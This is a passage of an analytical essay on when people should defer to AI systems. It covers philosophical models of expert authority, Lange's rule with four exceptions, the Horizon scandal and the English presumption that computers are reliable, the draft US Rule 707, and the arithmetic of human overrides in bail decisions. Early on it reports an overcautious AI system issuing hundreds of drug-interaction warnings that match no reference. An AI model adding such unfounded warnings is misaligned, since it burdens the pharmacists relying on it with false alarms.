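In words, if she learns only that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, her own estimate should also be at least t. It doesn't have to equal the expert's.

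According to the main theorem, when there are finitely many possibilities, she totally trusts the expert if and only if she expects a choice made with the expert's credences and her own values to be at least as good as any option she could pick now, whatever the options are. This is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as hers on every reasonable measure of accuracy, meaning every measure that rewards people for reporting their real credences.

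A small example shows that someone can totally trust a system without matching its probabilities. Suppose the pharmacist thinks it equally likely that two drugs do or don't interact, and knows that a system will report a probability of 0.9 if they do and 0.2 if they don't. She cannot match it, because it reports 0.9 only if the drugs interact, so that report should make her certain that they do. But she totally trusts it. If she learns that its estimate is at least 0.9, her credence is 1. If she learns only that its estimate is at least 0.2, which she already knew, her credence stays at 0.5. Both credences meet the condition for Total Trust, and the condition also holds for every other quantity in the example.

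Now suppose that holding back the dose causes 22 units of harm, and that giving it causes 40 if the drugs interact and none otherwise. On her own she gives the dose, which causes 20 units of harm on average. Deciding by the system's credences would mean holding the dose back at 0.9 and giving it at 0.2, which causes 11 on average, so she should let the system decide.

Suppose instead that the system reports 0.6 when the drugs don't interact. It still separates the two situations perfectly, but Total Trust fails, because she knows in advance that its estimate will be at least 0.6 and her own is only 0.5. If she adopted its credences, she would hold the dose back every time, at a cost of 22, which is worse than ignoring it. She does best by using the report as evidence. She can then infer from a report of 0.6 that the drugs don't interact, and her average cost is 11 again.

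An overcautious system can therefore be very informative and still be a bad one to defer to. This matters for the pharmacist because many of ChatGPT-5's 726 warnings matched nothing in the reference tool. But to use such a system as evidence, she needs a track record that shows how it behaves when there is no interaction.

### When the expert's advantage is uncertain

Sofia Bokros asks in *A Deference Model of Epistemic Authority* (2021) which policy gives a person the most accurate credences. If she fully defers to someone whose expected accuracy is higher than hers, she gets that higher expected accuracy. With any other policy, Bokros argues, she can usually expect to do worse. One reason is that she may count the same evidence twice, as when an expert has a credence of 0.86 in a claim, partly because of some study, and a layperson raises her own credence above 0.86 because she knows of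 the same study.

Lackey proposed following an expert except when one is certain that the expert is wrong, which she thinks would work better than always following the expert. Bokros replies that this works only if the layperson can reliably spot the expert's mistakes, in which case the expert is not the layperson's superior on those claims. The two views are similar because Bokros defines authority claim by claim, so what Lackey calls an exception is, for Bokros, a question outside the expert's authority. On either view, somebody has to identify those questions, and feeling certain is a poor guide unless people who feel certain are usually right.

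Bokros allows one real exception to full deference, for evidence the expert lacks. For example, an amateur detective might find a clue that the police haven't seen and that seems to point to a different suspect. The philosopher Adam Elga advises believing what the expert would believe if she had the clue too. But the amateur may be unable to work this out, because the clue might point back to the original suspect when combined with the rest of the police file. Bokros therefore thinks that the exception rarely applies, and that the natural thing to do is hand over the clue and then defer.

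Full deference also assumes that the layperson is sure who the superior is. If she has only a credence q that the expert knows better, Bokros recommends a weighted average:

new credence = q × (expert's credence) + (1 − q) × (own credence).

Suppose the system's credence in an interaction is 0.9 and the pharmacist's is 0.3. If she is 95% sure that the system knows better (q = 0.95), she should move to 0.87, and if she is only 60% sure, to 0.66. Her own view counts for something unless q is 1. Since people are almost never entitled to be that sure, Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is right in nearly all cases. The view comes close to full deference when a layperson consults a well-established expert. The result depends heavily on q, and the pharmacist cannot settle how far to trust the system by deferring to it.

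### Objections to preemption

If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, surely the patient should refuse. Zagzebski agrees, because the patient trusts his judgement that the doctor is a good guide to his health less than his belief that nobody should take that many pills. He can drop that judgement, and then he no longer has a duty to defer. In Bokros's rough numbers, the patient might be 99% sure of the doctor's superiority but 99.9999% sure that he should not take the pills, so he should give up the first belief.

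Lackey finds this reply hard to reconcile with preemption. If the patient's other evidence about pills no longer counts, she asks, how can the advice strike him as outrageous? He has to weigh it against what he already knows. Bokros answers that preemption bars the patient from using his evidence to settle the question of the pills directly, but lets him use it to judge whether the doctor deserves trust. This keeps the view consistent, but the patient still has to weigh all his evidence when deciding whether to trust the doctor.

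The reply works only when the hearer is very confident that the expert is wrong, and an AI system's mistakes will rarely be as obvious as 4,000 pills. Twice the safe dose may look normal to anyone who doesn't know the drug.

Lackey also worries about people raised in cults or among white supremacists, who may sincerely judge that their leaders know best. She argues that preemption would make their beliefs rational and keep out the evidence that might have changed their minds. If they eventually reject their leaders, they have little else to rely on, because for years they had no reason to collect evidence of their own. Pharmacists might be in a similar position if their hospital withdrew a system they had fully deferred to for ten years.

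Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy object that preemption cuts people off from good reasons they already have. A medical student might correctly work out why two drugs clash and then hear her professor say that they do. If the professor's word replaces her reasons, her belief rests on that word alone instead of on both, and she loses her understanding of why the drugs clash. Jäger counts understanding among our main rational aims and prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps people reason for themselves. Bokros's argument concerns only accuracy, so it does not rebut this objection.

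For Lackey, an adviser has to be able to answer questions. In one of her cases, an oncologist who hasn't seen the test results tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, purely because a competent colleague told her so. The oncologist may know the diagnosis is right, but she can't explain or defend it, and Lackey thinks an expert in that position should not flatly assert it. A doctor who passes on an AI system's diagnosis would often be in the same position.

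The adviser model helps less in choosing an AI system. Lackey suggests that people who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. These qualities are reasonable to want in a hospital's ethics consultant, but in a chatbot they may be little more than credibility cues.

### Authority without beliefs, and heeding without deferring

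Some philosophers would deny that an AI system can be an authority. On Alvin Goldman's account, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them. Rico Hauswald instead defines authority by function, as being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that some AI systems could qualify. Lange agrees in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). It seems clear to him that AI systems already serve as authorities, and he counts this against accounts that require beliefs.

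He uses Jäger's definition of an authority. A source is an authority for someone in some domain only if it is in a much better position than she is to reach the truth there, and she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach it. The requirement that the source be prepared to help covers honesty, which Bostrom's principle leaves out. But she can be wrong about any of these conditions without knowing it, so the definition doesn't help her recognise an authority.

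*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also holds that a technology has legitimate authority only if its users sufficiently understand what it does. People have good reason to rely on calculators because they know what a calculator can and cannot do. By this standard, a very accurate system would lack legitimate authority over users who had no idea of its limits. That seems too strict where someone else has tested the system thoroughly, since airline passengers rely on instruments they have never heard of. The standard is more plausible where users themselves have to notice when a task is beyond the system's abilities.

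Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku defend a compromise in *Why AI May Undermine Phronesis and What to Do About It* (2024). Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which people acquire by making judgements and learning from them. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argued that people will lose this wisdom if machines judge for them, even if the machines judge better. Tsai and Ku weigh that worry against Bostrom's principle and propose that people reason for themselves as much as possible while heeding a superintelligence's opinion whenever possible.

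In heeding, people first reach their own judgement. They then try to understand the machine's opinion and the reasoning and data behind it, compare it with their own, and take any difference seriously as a sign that they may have gone wrong. They then decide for themselves, tending to follow the machine when it is clearly superior. An obvious objection is that this work adds nothing if the machine's answer was right anyway. Tsai and Ku reply that saving effort is not the only aim, just as people who walk for their health don't mind that a car would be faster.

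The reply defends the effort but does not address the errors. If the pharmacist follows the 90% accurate system but keeps her own answer in a fifth of their disagreements, with no skill at choosing which, her accuracy falls to 86%. Tsai and Ku have in mind a perfect machine, so she would be wrong every time she kept her own answer in a disagreement. They claim that people can have both the practice and the better outcomes. She can have both if she reasons through the case first and then adopts the machine's answer even when she disagrees, but that last step is deference in the sense used here.

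### Lange's rule and its four exceptions

Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption are more serious for AI than for human experts. A strong statistical record may persuade users that a system already accounts for everything they know, even when it doesn't. Automated systems can shape what people see and read, so users may find it harder to notice that a source has misled them. A doctor who sets aside her own reasons to defer to an opaque system may get no reasons to replace them. He adds that AI systems do not hesitate or show self-doubt. That is less true of recent chatbots, which often express doubt and display what looks like their reasoning. However, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* links such displays to more deference.

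His alternative is a rule with exceptions. A user should defer to a system that qualifies as an authority unless one of four conditions holds:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- **Evidence of unreliability:** the system shows systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
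- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If any of them applies, she withholds or reconsiders her deference. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. Medical imaging tools come close when they have a narrow task, thorough clinical validation and a procedure for questioning odd results.

He presents this as a total evidence view, on which the user adds the system's output to her own reasons. The rule looks more like preemption with a list of exceptions, since a user who finds no exception defers. Her own reasons matter only if they are strong or unusual enough to trigger an exception. This may be sensible, because most people find a short list easier to follow than Bokros's formula. But milder doubts then have no effect. A pharmacist with a slight suspicion about each of 20 warnings would accept all 20, when she could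 have used the suspicions to decide which to look at first.

### Who decides whether an exception applies

Lange writes that conflicts and domain errors call for a human arbiter. He counts this as an advantage, because it gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. But someone can be wrong about whether an exception applies, so the regress of arbiters returns. How much trouble it causes depends on the exception.

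A domain mismatch is sometimes easy to establish. If developers validated the system only on adults and the patient is a child, a clerk could apply the exception. But in that case, the people who wrote down the system's limits have already done most of the judging, and they may have done it badly. For example, a limit as broad as "drug interactions" would have hidden GPT-4o-mini's weakness on longer drug lists.

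An individual user is poorly placed to find evidence that a system is unreliable. If its accuracy dropped from 90% to 80%, the pharmacist would on average get ten wrong answers in 50 instead of five, and she could notice the change only if she recognised most of them as wrong. A department that collects cases from many pharmacists has a better chance. Lange's position is also in some tension with itself. He argues against preemption partly because users may find it nearly impossible to see when an AI system has misled them, but his own rule depends on their seeing it.

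The third exception requires someone to decide whether the source that disagrees is comparably reliable. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The pharmacist's own opinion, which she would set aside under preemption, can then help her choose between them. If she is right 70% of the time and her errors are independent of theirs, siding with whichever system agrees with her will give the correct answer in 70% of those cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

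The exception for novel evidence is the easiest to abuse, because a pharmacist nearly always knows something about a patient that the system doesn't. If she invoked it in every disagreement, she would be back at 70%. Lange suggests giving the system the new information and asking for an updated assessment. This puts Elga's advice into practice, and it is much easier with a chatbot than with a chief inspector. It also leaves the system to judge what the evidence means, which the pharmacist is less likely to get right. The system may simply agree with her, but she can reduce that risk by entering the new fact in a fresh conversation without mentioning which answer she prefers.

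The rule also works only if users stay skilled enough to apply it. Lange hopes that watching for exceptions will maintain their skills. But if the system is very good, exceptions will be rare, and the pharmacist will get little practice recognising them. She may also stop forming her own opinion before she looks at the system's answer, which would leave her nothing to compare it with.

The rule can still work. Each exception can have its own stopping point, such as a published list of validated uses, a department's error log, a second system, or the same system with the new facts added. Bostrom describes a similar regress in a machine that must work out the expected value of every action before taking it. If each step of the calculation also counts as an action, the machine can never begin. His solution is for the machine to use an unexamined rule of thumb to pick a few options worth evaluating,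 and to revise that rule later.

A hospital could treat Lange's exceptions the same way, with the pharmacist's decision final for the day but open to later audit. The audit would have to include the answers she accepted as well as those she overrode, because reviewing only the overrides would never reveal an exception she had missed.

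## Software evidence in English courts: presumed reliable or proved each time

Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. This resembles Lange's rule of deferring unless there is a specific reason not to. Before 2000, a 1984 Act required proof in every case, so English law has tried both policies on the same kind of evidence.

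### Section 69 and its repeal

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which restricted the use of statements in computer-produced documents as evidence. To have such a statement admitted, the party relying on it had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

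The proof could be very weak. A party could submit a certificate from someone responsible for running the computer, vouching for it only to the best of his knowledge and belief. In *R v Shephard*, reported in 1993, the prosecution used till rolls to show that a customer had not paid for goods from Marks & Spencer. A store detective with no technical knowledge of the computer behind the tills testified that it had given no trouble, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that this was enough. Such a witness might have noticed a crash but probably not a wrong total.

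Section 69 could also endanger a sound prosecution. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), a driver contested a breath test because the clock in the testing machine was wrong. A lower court accepted the argument, and the prosecution had to appeal to the House of Lords to establish that the clock made no difference to the alcohol reading.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Following the legal scholar Colin Tapper, it argued that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from someone entering wrong data, a problem section 69 did little to address. It added that computers were becoming harder to certify as they grew more complex and were more often networked, and that a party holding a printout from someone else's computer might have no way to find out how that computer had been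 running. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000.

Courts then returned to an older presumption that mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights, are working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In a criminal trial, the prosecution can produce a computer record without proving anything about the computer. In theory, the defence only has to point to evidence that the computer may have been faulty. The prosecution must then prove that it was working properly.

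The weak point was the claim that computer errors are easy to see. The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, calls the Commission's reasoning a "colossal" error because it assumed that operators either see most computer errors or cause them. Many software faults are invisible to operators and unrelated to what they type.

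### Who could show that Horizon was wrong

In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built and run by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches, had to use it. When Horizon showed that a branch held less money than it should, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. It brought most of these cases itself, as a private prosecutor, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the repeal of section 69 when the Law Commission consulted on it.

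A subpostmaster could see only her own screen and printouts. Fujitsu kept the log of known errors and the detailed transaction data, and the Post Office could ask for them. To raise a doubt about Horizon, a defendant needed those records and an expert to interpret them. To get a judge to order disclosure, she had to explain why she thought the records would reveal a fault, which was hard to do before seeing them. The Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have noticed, and it did not tell the people it was prosecuting about them.

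Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, tried to rebut the presumption. In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted her for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for Fujitsu's error records without getting what they needed, so her expert witness could suggest ways Horizon might have failed but couldn't show that it had. The prosecutor told the jury that Misra would have been aware of any real computer problem, which was much the same assumption as the Law Commission's. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a bug that had affected about 60 branches and could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they didn't. A note of their meeting mentioned the possible effect on court cases, but nobody told the defence about the bug. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

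Many other defendants never tested the presumption. Jo Hamilton, a subpostmistress in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge on condition that she repaid the missing money and did not blame Horizon. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction, Misra's and 37 others. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating shortfalls shown by an unreliable system as real losses and leaving the accused to prove otherwise.

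A general rule of deference with a right of rebuttal works only if someone has both a reason to rebut and the means to do it. The subpostmasters had a reason but lacked the means, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Juries were formally the final arbiters of these cases, but the system's owner controlled what they could learn about it.

### The 2019 judgment and the 2024 Act

A judge was able to examine Horizon's records thoroughly only after 555 claimants brought a civil action. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, had not been "remotely robust", and that its successor also had a significant number of bugs. He found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

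The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop the subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the cost of bringing the case. No defendant in a single prosecution could have paid for litigation on this scale.

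An expert witness for the Post Office had argued that Horizon processed so many accounts correctly that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. The judge rejected this, and an example with invented numbers shows the flaw in this kind of argument. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one account a month, the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000, and 100 subpostmasters a year steal, each causing one real shortfall. Each year there would be 144 false shortfalls and 100 real ones, so about 59% of the shortfalls would be false even though the software got 99.9% of the accounts right.

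The presumption can therefore be true of nearly every computer record and still be a bad guide to the records that lead to prosecutions, because subpostmasters are prosecuted only when their accounts don't balance. Independent evidence, such as signs that the defendant had spent the missing money, could show which thefts were real, but in the cases where the Court of Appeal quashed convictions, the prosecution had depended on Horizon's figures.

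Counts of the convictions vary. Solicitors Journal gives more than 700 between 2000 and 2015. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that legislation in 2024 overturned about 900, after more than 100 people had won appeals. The counts differ partly because other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service, brought some of the cases.

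The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, quashed convictions without individual review. It applied to listed offences, such as theft and false accounting, allegedly committed within a set period by people working in a branch that used Horizon. It excluded cases that the Court of Appeal had already decided. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people, and required anyone who wanted compensation to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence. Parliament replaced a rule of trusting Horizon with a rule of disregarding it because individual appeals were taking too long.

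No such rule covers Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s. Forensic investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused shortfalls for which the Post Office blamed users. Kevan Jones, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for the subpostmasters, counts 29 people whom the Post Office prosecuted. Flinders reported in February 2026 that the government wanted these cases to go through the normal appeal process and that no court had yet overturned a Capture conviction.

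Capture users were prosecuted while section 69 was in force, so their cases bear on the choice between the two policies. One of them, Patricia Owen, received a suspended prison sentence in 1998 for stealing £6,000. If her conviction and others like it turn out to be wrong, the requirement of proof did not prevent them, which would not be surprising if a store detective's word could satisfy it. Nobody has compared the rates of wrongful conviction under the two policies, so the claim that section 69 would have saved the Horizon defendants is a guess. Fujitsu might have had to mention its error log in an honest certificate, but a careless one would have made Horizon look better tested than it was.

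### What could replace the presumption

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in January 2025 on whether to keep the presumption. Its foreword sums up the current law as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. The ministry asked how hard the presumption is to rebut in practice, and whether there are enough qualified experts to support a stricter rule.

The main argument against simply restoring section 69 is volume. The ministry points out that the section's wording could now cover text messages, emails and social media posts. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* says that an average fraud case contains more than four million documents. If every phone and server behind them needed a certificate, officials would sign most of the certificates without investigating, and a real warning would be easy to miss. Prosecutions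 might also collapse over irrelevant faults, such as the clock fault in *McKeown*.

The ministry therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, and excluding evidence that a device merely captures or records. The reform would cover accounting systems such as Horizon, programs that detect fraud or plagiarism, and automated reports based on records that people enter into devices. It would not cover messages, photographs, data extracted from phones, or breathalyser readouts. Breathalyser readouts are an odd exclusion on this basis, because a breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a measurement. A better reason to exclude them may be that people can test the same model on samples of known strength.

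A stricter rule would also have to deal with systems that make mistakes while working as designed. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of a research project on AI in criminal justice, raises this problem. It calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated because police and prosecutors now use systems with probabilistic outputs, including tools that identify suspects from their faces or other physical features. Suppose a face-matching program wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people. If the police compare a suspect's photograph with a million others, they can expect about 100 false matches without any malfunction. Correctly presuming that the program was working properly would not show whether the defendant was the right person.

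Marshall and colleagues had proposed a middle course in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The party relying on a computer record would first disclose documents that any well-run system should already have, such as error logs, records of changes to the software, and audits. It would have to prove reliability only if those documents gave grounds for doubt. This would give defendants some way to rebut the evidence, at much less cost than full proof in every case. The scheme would still depend on the system's owner keeping honest logs and handing them over, and defendants would have to pay an expert to read them.

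In September 2026 the ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", and the presumption appears to have remained in force. The government has accepted recommendations to change the rules on disclosure, which govern what material the defence receives. Police will be able to use AI to identify, sort and summarise files that officers now review by hand. The AI could help a defendant by finding a relevant error log among millions of files, but if it misses the log, she may have to rebut evidence from one program with material that another program has selected.

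### American judges and Rule 702

In American federal courts, by contrast, a judge must screen expert evidence before the jury hears it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit claiming that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told judges to admit scientific testimony only if it was relevant and rested on reliable methods. It suggested asking whether anyone could test the theory and had done so, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often the method gave wrong answers, what standards governed its use, and whether the field generally accepted it.

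Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists four: the testimony must help the judge or jury decide the facts, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets them.

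The judge is thus the first arbiter, and the jury decides how much weight to give the evidence she admits. Chief Justice Rehnquist feared that *Daubert* would turn judges into "amateur scientists", much as Hand and Brewer doubted that lay people could choose between experts. But a judge who can't measure a method's error rate can often still ask whether anyone has. If an English judge had asked that about Horizon, the Post Office would have had to answer before the trial continued.

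Rule 702 covers an AI system if an expert witness relies on it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a gap when nobody offers an expert. For example, a technician who merely "pressed the button" might present a facial recognition match with no idea how the system works. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) says that a party offering such output usually must show only that it is relevant and authentic. Authentic roughly means that the evidence is what the party claims it is, which can be true of an unreliable result.

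The advisory committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would have covered the same conclusion from a human witness. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice voting against.

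### Objections to Rule 707

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice feared that courts would apply expert standards to surveillance footage and location data, which they now admit routinely. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her wording focuses on what the machine contributed, but someone must still decide when a program has drawn a conclusion. The English ministry faces the same problem with its distinction between generating and recording.

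Another objection was about the vocabulary of Rule 702. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published, one critic complained that each reader would have to work out how terms meant for human experts apply to models and algorithms, and urged the committee to write separate standards for machines. With separate standards, though, the same output would face one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did.

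The Department of Justice argued that existing rules already cover the relevant evidence, and predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". Some commentators saw no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The cost objection is harder to answer. Experts on complex AI systems are expensive, and critics warned of an "uneven playing field" that would favour rich litigants, who could also use hearings on reliability to cause delay. A strict rule would hurt a poor claimant who wants to rely on an AI tool, but it would help a poor defendant whose opponent is using one, which was the subpostmasters' position.

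Makers of commercial tools are also reluctant to disclose their methods and error rates. Under Rule 707, a party that could not get this information might be unable to use the evidence, so it would have a reason to choose a tool from a more open maker. Under the English presumption, the lack of information harms the opposing party, and the owner of a faulty system has a reason to reveal as little as possible.

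The committee's May 2026 redraft meets several of the objections. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions. They would also consider the means of rebuttal that Misra lacked, namely the records the system keeps and access to it for independent evaluators and the opposing party.

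The redraft might still not have covered Horizon, because it defines artificial intelligence as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a program that adds up a branch's transactions arguably makes none of these. The broader phrase that many people disliked would have covered Horizon more easily, but only if a court had treated Horizon's figures as equivalent to expert testimony.

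On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the redraft out for comment until it had heard from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. They struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

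Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes instead to extend the definition of hearsay to what AI systems say, a solution that Solum (2026) recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. No existing rule clearly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. If a person had told the officer this, the testimony would be hearsay, which courts generally exclude unless it fits one of many exceptions. Furman's committee doubts that the hearsay rule suits AI systems, because the rule's remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

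Much would depend on which exceptions applied. The existing exception for business records admits records that an organisation makes routinely, unless the opponent shows that the records' source or preparation makes them untrustworthy. An American defendant facing AI output admitted under that exception would have the same burden as the subpostmasters, and would need access to the system to meet it.

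## Bail judges and radiologists who may overrule a score

In many American courts, a bail judge sees a computed risk score for each defendant and may ignore it, a freedom the subpostmasters did not have with their system's output. Researchers have measured whether people get better results by overruling the system in bail decisions and in some medical ones.

### When checking beats accepting everything

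Suppose a system is right with probability *a*. A checker reviews its outputs and flags the ones she doubts. She correctly flags a share *s* of the system's errors and falsely flags a share *f* of its correct outputs. Each flagged case goes to a fallback, such as her own judgement or a colleague's. The fallback is right with probability *w* when the system erred and with probability *r* when the system was right. Usually *r* is higher than *w*, because questions that are easy for the system are often easy for people too.

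Checking repairs a proportion s(1 − a)w of all cases and spoils a proportion fa(1 − r), so accuracy after checking is

a + s(1 − a)w − fa(1 − r).

This is higher than *a* when the repairs outnumber the spoiled cases, which means that

s/f > [a/(1 − a)] × [(1 − r)/w].

The left side measures how well the checker tells errors from correct outputs. On the right side, the first factor is the odds that the system is correct, and the second gets smaller as the fallback improves.

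Take a checker with s = 0.6 and f = 0.2, and a fallback with w = 0.5 and r = 0.7. In 1,000 cases, she would get these results with a weaker and a stronger system:

| | System right 70% of the time | System right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 180 of 300 | 60 of 100 |
| Errors repaired | 90 | 30 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 140 of 700 | 180 of 900 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 42 | 54 |
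| Accuracy after checking | 74.8% | 87.6% |

Her skill is the same in both columns, with s/f equal to 3. She needs a ratio above 1.4 to improve the weaker system and above 5.4 to improve the stronger one, so she improves the first and makes the second worse. She breaks even with a system that is right five times in six.

A more accurate system needs a better checker, because there are fewer errors for her to find and more correct outputs she could spoil. If the system were right 99% of the time, the required ratio would be 59.4, so if she caught 60% of the errors, she could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of the correct outputs. Catching 60% would probably also be harder, since developers tend to fix the obvious mistakes first.

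Improving the fallback can help as much as improving the checker. If a colleague reviewed each flagged case and upheld the system's correct answers 90% of the time instead of 70%, the checker in the second column would raise accuracy to 91.2%.

The condition so far applies when all mistakes are equally harmful. If they aren't, its right side has to be multiplied by the harm of spoiling a correct output, divided by the harm of leaving an error in place. Suppose the stronger system's errors are missed drug interactions, and each does twice as much harm as holding back a safe dose. The required ratio then falls from 5.4 to 2.7, and checking is worthwhile even though it produces more mistakes than it repairs. If spoiling a correct output did more harm than leaving an error, the required ratio would rise. The checker also needs time for the 240 cases she flags with the stronger system, which would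 take 20 hours at five minutes each.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern argument about overrides with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. But he also described an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone should then abandon the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

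A broken leg is a good reason to override because it is rare, easy to confirm and almost decisive. Someone who overrides only for reasons like this will miss most of the system's errors but will hardly ever override a correct output. If she flags 2% of the errors and one in 10,000 of the correct outputs, her ratio is 200. With the fallback above, that is enough to slightly improve even a system that is right 99% of the time.

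The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), worry that people too readily see "broken legs", unusual facts that would justify overruling a formula. They use the term "selective defection" for following a successful rule except when there seems to be good reason to abandon it. They point to studies in which experts who could see a formula's prediction and depart from it did worse than the formula alone, even though selective defection appears to add the experts' knowledge to the formula. People can find something unusual about almost any case, and they seldom learn what would have happened if they had kept to the rule.

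Bishop and Trout accept that some defections are justified. They disagree with defenders of expert judgement mostly about how well people recognise the justified ones, which is a question about the size of *f*. Lange's exception for novel evidence also lets users defect, so it carries the same risk.

Being very sure isn't enough to justify overruling a score either. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) concerns two or more forecasters whose probabilities are calibrated, so that events to which one of them gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Any fixed method for turning their probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict will do worse than the least accurate forecaster in some situations, unless it in effect always follows the same forecaster. One method that can still work is to let one party decide in general and have the other only catch obvious errors, which is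 close to Meehl's example. The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every possible situation, so people who know more about their own situation, for instance that two forecasters make independent errors, can often combine forecasts successfully.

### What bail judges did with their discretion

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. A points system calculated the scores from facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges. The system recommended detention for the roughly 16% of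 defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, and release, sometimes with regular check-ins, for everyone else.

The report also contained facts that the points system ignored, including a detailed description of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone number, and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Most judges made their decision from this report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

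By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. This makes their decisions unusually easy to evaluate, but two problems remain.

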